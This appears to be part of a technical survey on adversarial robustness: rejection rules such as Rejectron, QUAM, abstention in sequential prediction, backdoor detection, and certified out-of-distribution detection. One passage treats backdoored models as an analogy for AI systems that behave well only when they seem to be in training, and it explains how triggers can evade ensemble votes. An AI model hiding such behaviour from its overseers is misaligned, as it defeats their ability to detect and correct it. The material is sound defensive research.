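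A gradient attack can reach an input however rarely it occurs naturally, whereas best-of-$n$ selection can make any kind of response at most $n$ times as likely. If the language model writes a certain kind of overrated response once in a billion attempts, the best of 12,500 will be of that kind at most once in 80,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. Once the model writes an overrated response, training makes similar ones more common, and later steps can build on them. Because training uses the ensemble's combined score, it also adapts to any penalty for disagreement without anyone designing an attack.

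The KL penalty is the closest equivalent to a perturbation budget, but it limits changes in probability, not in quality. Suppose a language model writes lists 8% of the time. If it changes to always writing lists, with their relative probabilities unchanged, its KL divergence from the original model is $\ln(1/0.08)\approx2.5$ nats. Choosing the best of 64 responses can produce a divergence of up to 3.2 nats.

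## Rejection rules with proofs against arbitrary inputs

Five networks trained from random starting weights may still all agree about a forged scan. The bank could instead look at the incoming scans first, then search for a classifier that fits the training data as well as the current one but contradicts it on those scans. This idea and related ones have led to rejection rules with proofs that hold for arbitrary test inputs. Most of these proofs only limit how often errors happen, so a rule can still err on an individual input.

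### Searching for a classifier that disagrees

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, present an algorithm called Rejectron, which receives its test inputs in a batch. It starts with $n$ labelled training inputs and $n$ unlabelled test inputs. The test inputs are natural at first, but an attacker who knows the training data, the algorithm and the trained classifier may replace any number of them with anything at all. There are two labels, and the correct classifier $f$ belongs to a known class $C$. Rejectron works as follows:

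1. It fits a classifier $h$ from $C$ to the training labels.
2. It searches $C$ for the classifier $c$ with the highest score. The score is the share of test inputs, among those not yet rejected, on which $c$ contradicts $h$, minus $n+1$ times the share of training inputs on which it does.
3. If the score is above $\varepsilon$, it rejects every input on which $c$ and $h$ differ and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops and labels the remaining inputs with $h$.

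A single disagreement between $c$ and $h$ on the training data lowers the objective by $(n+1)/n$, which is more than the test inputs can contribute, so $c$ has to match $h$ on all the training data. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. Step 2 is ordinary training on an artificial dataset, which contains each training input $n+1$ times with $h$'s label and each remaining test input once with the opposite label.

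Suppose the bank wants to know whether customers have ticked a box on a form. Let $x$ be the share of the box that is dark, and let $C$ contain all threshold classifiers, which return "ticked" if $x$ is at least some threshold. The true threshold is 0.6. In ten training scans, five blank boxes have $x$ between 0.05 and 0.3, and five ticked boxes have $x$ between 0.7 and 0.95. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 fits these scans, and training happens to return the classifier $h$ with threshold 0.4. A forger who knows this submits four blank boxes with smudges that raise $x$ to 0.5, and $h$ labels them "ticked". The other six boxes in the batch are natural and easy.

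With $\varepsilon=0.1$, Rejectron finds that a threshold of 0.6 also fits the training data and contradicts $h$ on four of the ten test inputs. This gives a score of 0.4, which exceeds $\varepsilon$, so Rejectron rejects every input from 0.4 up to 0.6. No other threshold that fits the training data contradicts $h$ on the six remaining boxes, so the algorithm stops. Five thresholds fitted from random starts might all have been below 0.5, and would then have agreed on the forged boxes. But if the forger submits only one smudged box, the best score is 0.1, which does not exceed $\varepsilon$, so Rejectron accepts the box and mislabels it.

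### What Rejectron guarantees

The bounds depend on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For thresholds $d=1$, because no threshold labels a lighter box "ticked" and a darker one "blank". Let

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta .$$

If Rejectron runs with $\varepsilon=\varepsilon^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every batch the attacker could create, at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of the batch is both accepted and mislabelled, and the rule rejects at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of the original natural inputs.

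The first half holds because $f$ is itself in $C$ and matches all the training labels. If the accepted inputs that $h$ mislabelled made up more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, $f$ would score above $\varepsilon$ and the algorithm could not stop. The second half holds because Rejectron never rejects a training input, and natural test inputs come from the same distribution. A rule from a limited family that accepts all $n$ training inputs is unlikely to reject many natural ones.

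With $n=60{,}000$, $d=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, $\varepsilon^*$ is 2.4%, which allows about 1,400 mislabelled inputs in a batch. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.1% allows only 60, but the bound on wrongly rejected natural inputs rises to 56%. Thresholds do much better in practice, because those that fit the training scans can disagree only on inputs in the gap between the two groups of scans. For some other classes, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

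The bound exceeds 100% once $d$ reaches about 1,800, and large neural networks would need a far larger $d$. A network that can memorise arbitrary labels can fit all the training data and still label every test input differently from $h$, so Rejectron would reject the whole batch. It would make no errors, but the clerk would have to read every cheque. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best classifier in $C$, which nobody can ensure for a neural network.

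In the earlier example of the four faint dots, the deceptive model and the correct one both fit the same 60,000 labels. Rejectron could start with the deceptive model and still find the correct one if enough scans in the batch had the dots. The mixture protects even a single dotted scan, but only if the correct model has enough prior weight.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. This version trains a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images and rejects images that clearly look like test images. The attacker took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and submitted 3,000 near-copies of each, with one pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 levels. The simplified version kept both errors and false rejections low. SelectiveNet, which decides what to reject without seeing the test batch, had an error rate of 0.02% on natural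 letters and 77% on the attacked test set. Half of the attacked set was natural, so the 77% is probably the error rate on the attacker's images alone. The theorem does not cover the simplified version, which the attacker did not try to evade.

If no classifier in $C$ is perfect, the guarantee weakens quickly. If the best one errs on a fraction $\eta$ of both training and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and rejection rates both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 3.5% for $\eta=1\%$. An attacker can also violate the assumption about test inputs by submitting mostly inputs on which that classifier errs.

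### Adversarial models for one input at a time

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, use a similar search on neural networks, without a proof. Their method, QUAM, changes the weights of the model and leaves the input alone. For a test input $x$ and a trained network with weights $w$, it looks for

$$\max_{w'}\ D\big(p(\cdot\mid x,w),\,p(\cdot\mid x,w')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(w')\le L(w)+\gamma ,$$

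where $D$ measures how much two predictions differ and $L$ is the training loss. Searching for any difference kept leading to similar solutions, so QUAM runs one search per label and tries to make the network return that label. The uncertainty score is the average difference over all the networks found along the way, with more weight on those that fit the training data better.

Random starts can miss networks that fit the training data well. In a toy problem with three classes, none of 50 separately trained networks favoured the third class at a point far from the training data. QUAM found networks that favoured it there and also fit the training data well.

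The table gives the AUROC for three detection tasks and for finding the classifier's own errors. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong with high confidence. The ImageNet ensemble combines networks of different sizes.

| | One network's entropy | Deep ensemble | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, after training on digits | 0.888 | 0.924 | 0.937 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.626 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
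| ImageNet-A | 0.792 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Own errors on ImageNet | 0.867 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

The QUAM paper tested "adversarial examples" only with ImageNet-A. It did not test any attack that alters images, adaptive or otherwise. On ImageNet, QUAM changed only the network's last layer, so its score depends only on the features that the earlier layers compute. Liang and colleagues altered a chest X-ray so that its features nearly matched those of a familiar picture, and an X-ray altered this way should also get nearly the same QUAM score as the picture. Even when QUAM searches all the weights, a low score may only mean that the gradient search failed to find a network that disagrees.

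### An adversary who inserts inputs into a natural stream

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that arrive one at a time, as when a bank has to answer each customer immediately and cannot wait for a batch. At each step, an adversary either inserts an input or allows a natural one. The learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Wrong predictions always count against the learner, but abstentions count only on natural inputs.

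A learner of thresholds can predict only when every threshold that fits the labels so far gives the same answer, and abstain in the gap where they disagree. It then never makes a mistake. A learner that had to answer every time could be wrong at every step, because the adversary can always choose an input inside the gap. After $n$ natural inputs, the next one falls in the gap only if it is the closest natural input to the true threshold on its side. At most two of the $n+1$ inputs fit this description, so the chance is at most $2/(n+1)$. Inserted inputs can only narrow the gap, so they don't weaken this bound. Over 60,000 natural inputs, the learner is expected to abstain at most about 22 times. This count leaves out abstentions on inserted inputs, so an adversary could still overload whoever reviews the abstentions.

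This strict rule fails for slightly richer classes. If a classifier labels one interval "positive" and the learner has received only negatives, a narrow positive interval could lie between any two of them, so the learner would abstain almost every time. Goel and colleagues therefore allow some mistakes, as long as each one rules out many classifiers. Their general learner is given the natural distribution and tracks the probability that the remaining classifiers can label $k$ fresh natural inputs in every possible way. It abstains if this probability would stay above 60% of its current value whichever label is correct. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the probability higher, so a mistake cuts the probability by at least 40%. On average, it makes at most $d^2\log T$ mistakes and abstains on at most $6d$ natural inputs over $T$ steps.

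Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve this to at most

$$\frac{d\,\ln(1+T)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

mistakes and an average of at most two abstentions on natural inputs. For $d=1$ and 60,000 steps, the limit is 38 mistakes, whatever the adversary inserts.

The bank doesn't know the exact distribution of its natural scans, which makes the guarantees much weaker. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first algorithm for this setting that covers all classes with finite VC dimension $d$. When it balances mistakes and abstentions, both grow roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to the order of $\sqrt{dT}$. For $d=1$ and a million steps, that is about 1,000 instead of 32,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic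 factors. This is close to the best possible. Yu and Blanchard prove that for some class with $d=1$, an adversary can force any learner to make, on average, at least 31 mistakes or 500 needless abstentions in a million steps.

These two algorithms assume an adversary who chooses all the inserted inputs in advance. An adversary who adapts is more dangerous, such as a forger who sees which cheques the bank accepts and adjusts the next one. Against adaptive adversaries, Blanchard and colleagues give bounds only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. Those bounds include a term that grows as $p^5$, where $p$ is the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel digit, $p^5$ is about $3\times10^{14}$.

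All these results require correct labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, extends the threshold case to labels with random errors when the learner knows the natural distribution. It also corrects parts of Goel and colleagues' argument for the case where that distribution is unknown.

### A vote that exposes a hidden trigger

In the previous cases, the attacker changes the inputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the attacker change the model as well, and define a game:

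1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

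The defender can inspect the suspect function and draw as many natural inputs as needed, and wins by using an ensemble. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ natural inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the label of the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's label.

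Each sample has at least a four in five chance of missing every input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. When it does, the predictor learns only from $f$'s labels and usually returns $f$'s answer for a random input. The defender's chance of error is at most $15d\varepsilon$ plus a term that shrinks as the number of votes grows. If $f$ and $f^*$ differ on one input in a million, $15d\varepsilon$ is 0.15% for $d=100$ but above 100% for $d=100{,}000$. The vote also takes a lot of computation. For $d=100$, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs and needs about 1,400 votes to make the remaining term negligible.

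No detector can do fundamentally better, because the highest possible probability of winning is the larger of one half and $1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)$, where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means a quantity equal to $d\varepsilon$ up to a constant factor.

The proof depends on the trigger being random. A learning algorithm that is right about 99.9% of natural inputs is very likely to be right about a random one, but an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick it from the other 0.1%. The proof also requires the attacker to choose $f$ before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on one input and 0 on all others, and the attacker may choose $f$ after seeing the trigger. The attacker lets $f$ return 1 on the trigger and $f^*$ return 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender receives a function that returns 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated input,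 so the defender cannot tell the two cases apart.

The theorem therefore does not cover the four faint dots if natural scans never have them. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only when they seem to be in training, and they say the flaw in this analogy is that the backdoor's trigger is random. In such an AI system, the trigger would come from the training process, and a vote among functions from similar training might have the same trigger.

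Another obstacle is that the predictor in the proof takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learning algorithm, an efficient vote exists too. But for general circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the trigger. For decision trees and uniformly distributed inputs, the defender only needs to check whether the input leads to an unusually deep branch, which few random inputs reach.

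### A robust detector is also a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, detecting that an image has been tampered with is easier than recovering its correct label by at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

If a detector accepts a natural image $x$ with the correct label, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance $\varepsilon$, it can be used to build a classifier that correctly labels any altered image $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier returns the detector's label. If not, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because the detector accepts $x$, which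 is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. The returned label is correct because any image the search finds is within $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ of $x$, where the detector correctly labels every image it accepts.

A deep ensemble that rejects inputs when its members disagree is a detector in this sense. If it stopped every attack within 8 brightness levels on 90% of images, it could be turned into a classifier with 90% accuracy against attacks within 4 levels. The best such classifier Tramèr knew of for CIFAR-10 had 79% accuracy.

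Tramèr compared the published claims of 14 detectors with the best classifiers at half the perturbation budget. For 12 of the detectors, the claim implied a classifier far better than any known. The table shows four detectors, including the last two from earlier sections.

| Detector and dataset | Budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's detector, CIFAR-10 | 2.9 ($L_2$) | at least 75% | 30% |
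| Roth's detector, CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feinman's detector, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ($L_2$) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | 1.0 ($L_2$) | at least 67% | 54% |

Carlini and Wagner had broken Feinman's detector, and He and colleagues had broken feature squeezing. Most of the claims were based on static attacks. A claim below the best classifier's accuracy, such as the one for Roth's detector, could be true without a breakthrough, though it may still be false. The claim for one of the other detectors was at least 74% on MNIST with a budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

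The reduction does not prove such claims false. Searching around $\hat x$ is intractable for a neural network, and perhaps unlimited computation would make robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts this because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% accuracy on altered training images, which suggests that the limit is data rather than computation. The proof also requires a true distance, so it does not cover attacks that replace a patch of the image. It also does not apply when only a detector's AUROC is reported, because the AUROC does not determine the error rate at any particular threshold.

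Conversely, a classifier that is robust within $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust within $\varepsilon$ if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$. This is practical with a certified classifier, for which a program can prove robustness at a given input. The system accepts the input only if the proof succeeds. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had a proven accuracy of 39% at 4 levels, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8 levels. Allowing rejection therefore seems to double the perturbation size a system can withstand, with little other benefit.

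### Certified low confidence near unfamiliar images

Other certificates concern images that belong to none of the classes. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) trains a network so that its confidence is provably low on such an image and on every image within a small $L_\infty$ distance of it.

They use interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network. Suppose a unit computes $2a-b$, and the attacker can move $a$ and $b$ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The unit's output is then between $2(0.4)-0.6=0.2$ and $2(0.6)-0.4=0.8$. Repeating this for every layer limits how far one class's logit can lead another's. With ten classes, if no logit can lead any other by more than 0.97, the highest probability is at most

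$$\frac{1}{1+9e^{-0.97}}\approx 22.7\%.$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues report this figure for a photograph of a chimpanzee and a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has no chimpanzee class. It holds for every change of up to 0.01 per colour value, or about two and a half brightness levels. The method treats each unit's inputs as independent, which can make the limits loose, so the true maximum may be lower.

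Training penalizes high upper limits on confidence for a collection of 50 million varied photographs. For CIFAR-10, the strict penalty worked better when applied only to the easier photographs in each batch, for instance the 80% with the lowest limits. Some photographs in the collection show objects from the CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence around those also lowered confidence on CIFAR-10 images. With this adjustment, the guarantees barely reduced accuracy and extended to kinds of images absent from training.

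A certificate of this kind covers all the images near one unfamiliar image. A bank can compute certificates for a large sample to learn what share of such images the system would reject under any attack within the budget. This is stronger evidence than a failed gradient search, but it applies only to unfamiliar images like those in the sample. It does not cover a 3 that a forger has altered to read as an 8, because the original belongs to a known class. The method also applies to single networks. An ensemble that averages probabilities could be certified by certifying every member, because the average of the members' limits is a valid limit on the ensemble's confidence.

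*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) uses a certified network to estimate the probability $q$ that an image is familiar and an ordinary network to classify it. A joint classifier combines their outputs. Suppose it gives the ordinary network's answer a weight of $q$ and spreads the remaining probability evenly over $K$ labels. Its confidence then cannot exceed $q+(1-q)/K$, however overconfident the ordinary network is. If an attacker cannot raise $q$ above 0.1 and there are ten labels, the limit is 19%. This design also prevents confidence from staying high very far from the training data, with almost no loss of accuracy.

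### Rejection theory in 2026

Recent theoretical work mostly follows Rejectron and tries to make such rules faster or less dependent on a perfect classifier. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) allows errors in both training and test labels. If a reference classifier errs on a share $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ of training inputs and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ of test inputs, the share of test inputs that its rule accepts and mislabels is at most

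$$\lambda_{\text{test}}+R\,(\lambda_{\text{train}}+\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}})+\varepsilon ,$$

where $\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}$ is the fitted classifier's training error and $R>1$ is a parameter. With $R=10$ and all three error rates at 1%, the limit is 21% plus $\varepsilon$. The result requires that polynomials can closely approximate the reference classifier from above and below, and an attacker can still raise $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ by choosing inputs on which the reference classifier is wrong.

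A simpler safeguard accepts or rejects the whole test set at once, whereas Rejectron rejects individual inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that these two kinds of learning are equivalent when the algorithm has to work for every training distribution. Whether they remain equivalent for one fixed training distribution is an open question.

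*Learning When to Stop* (2026) adapts Rejectron's approach for imitation learning where the environment reacts to actions differently than it did in training.
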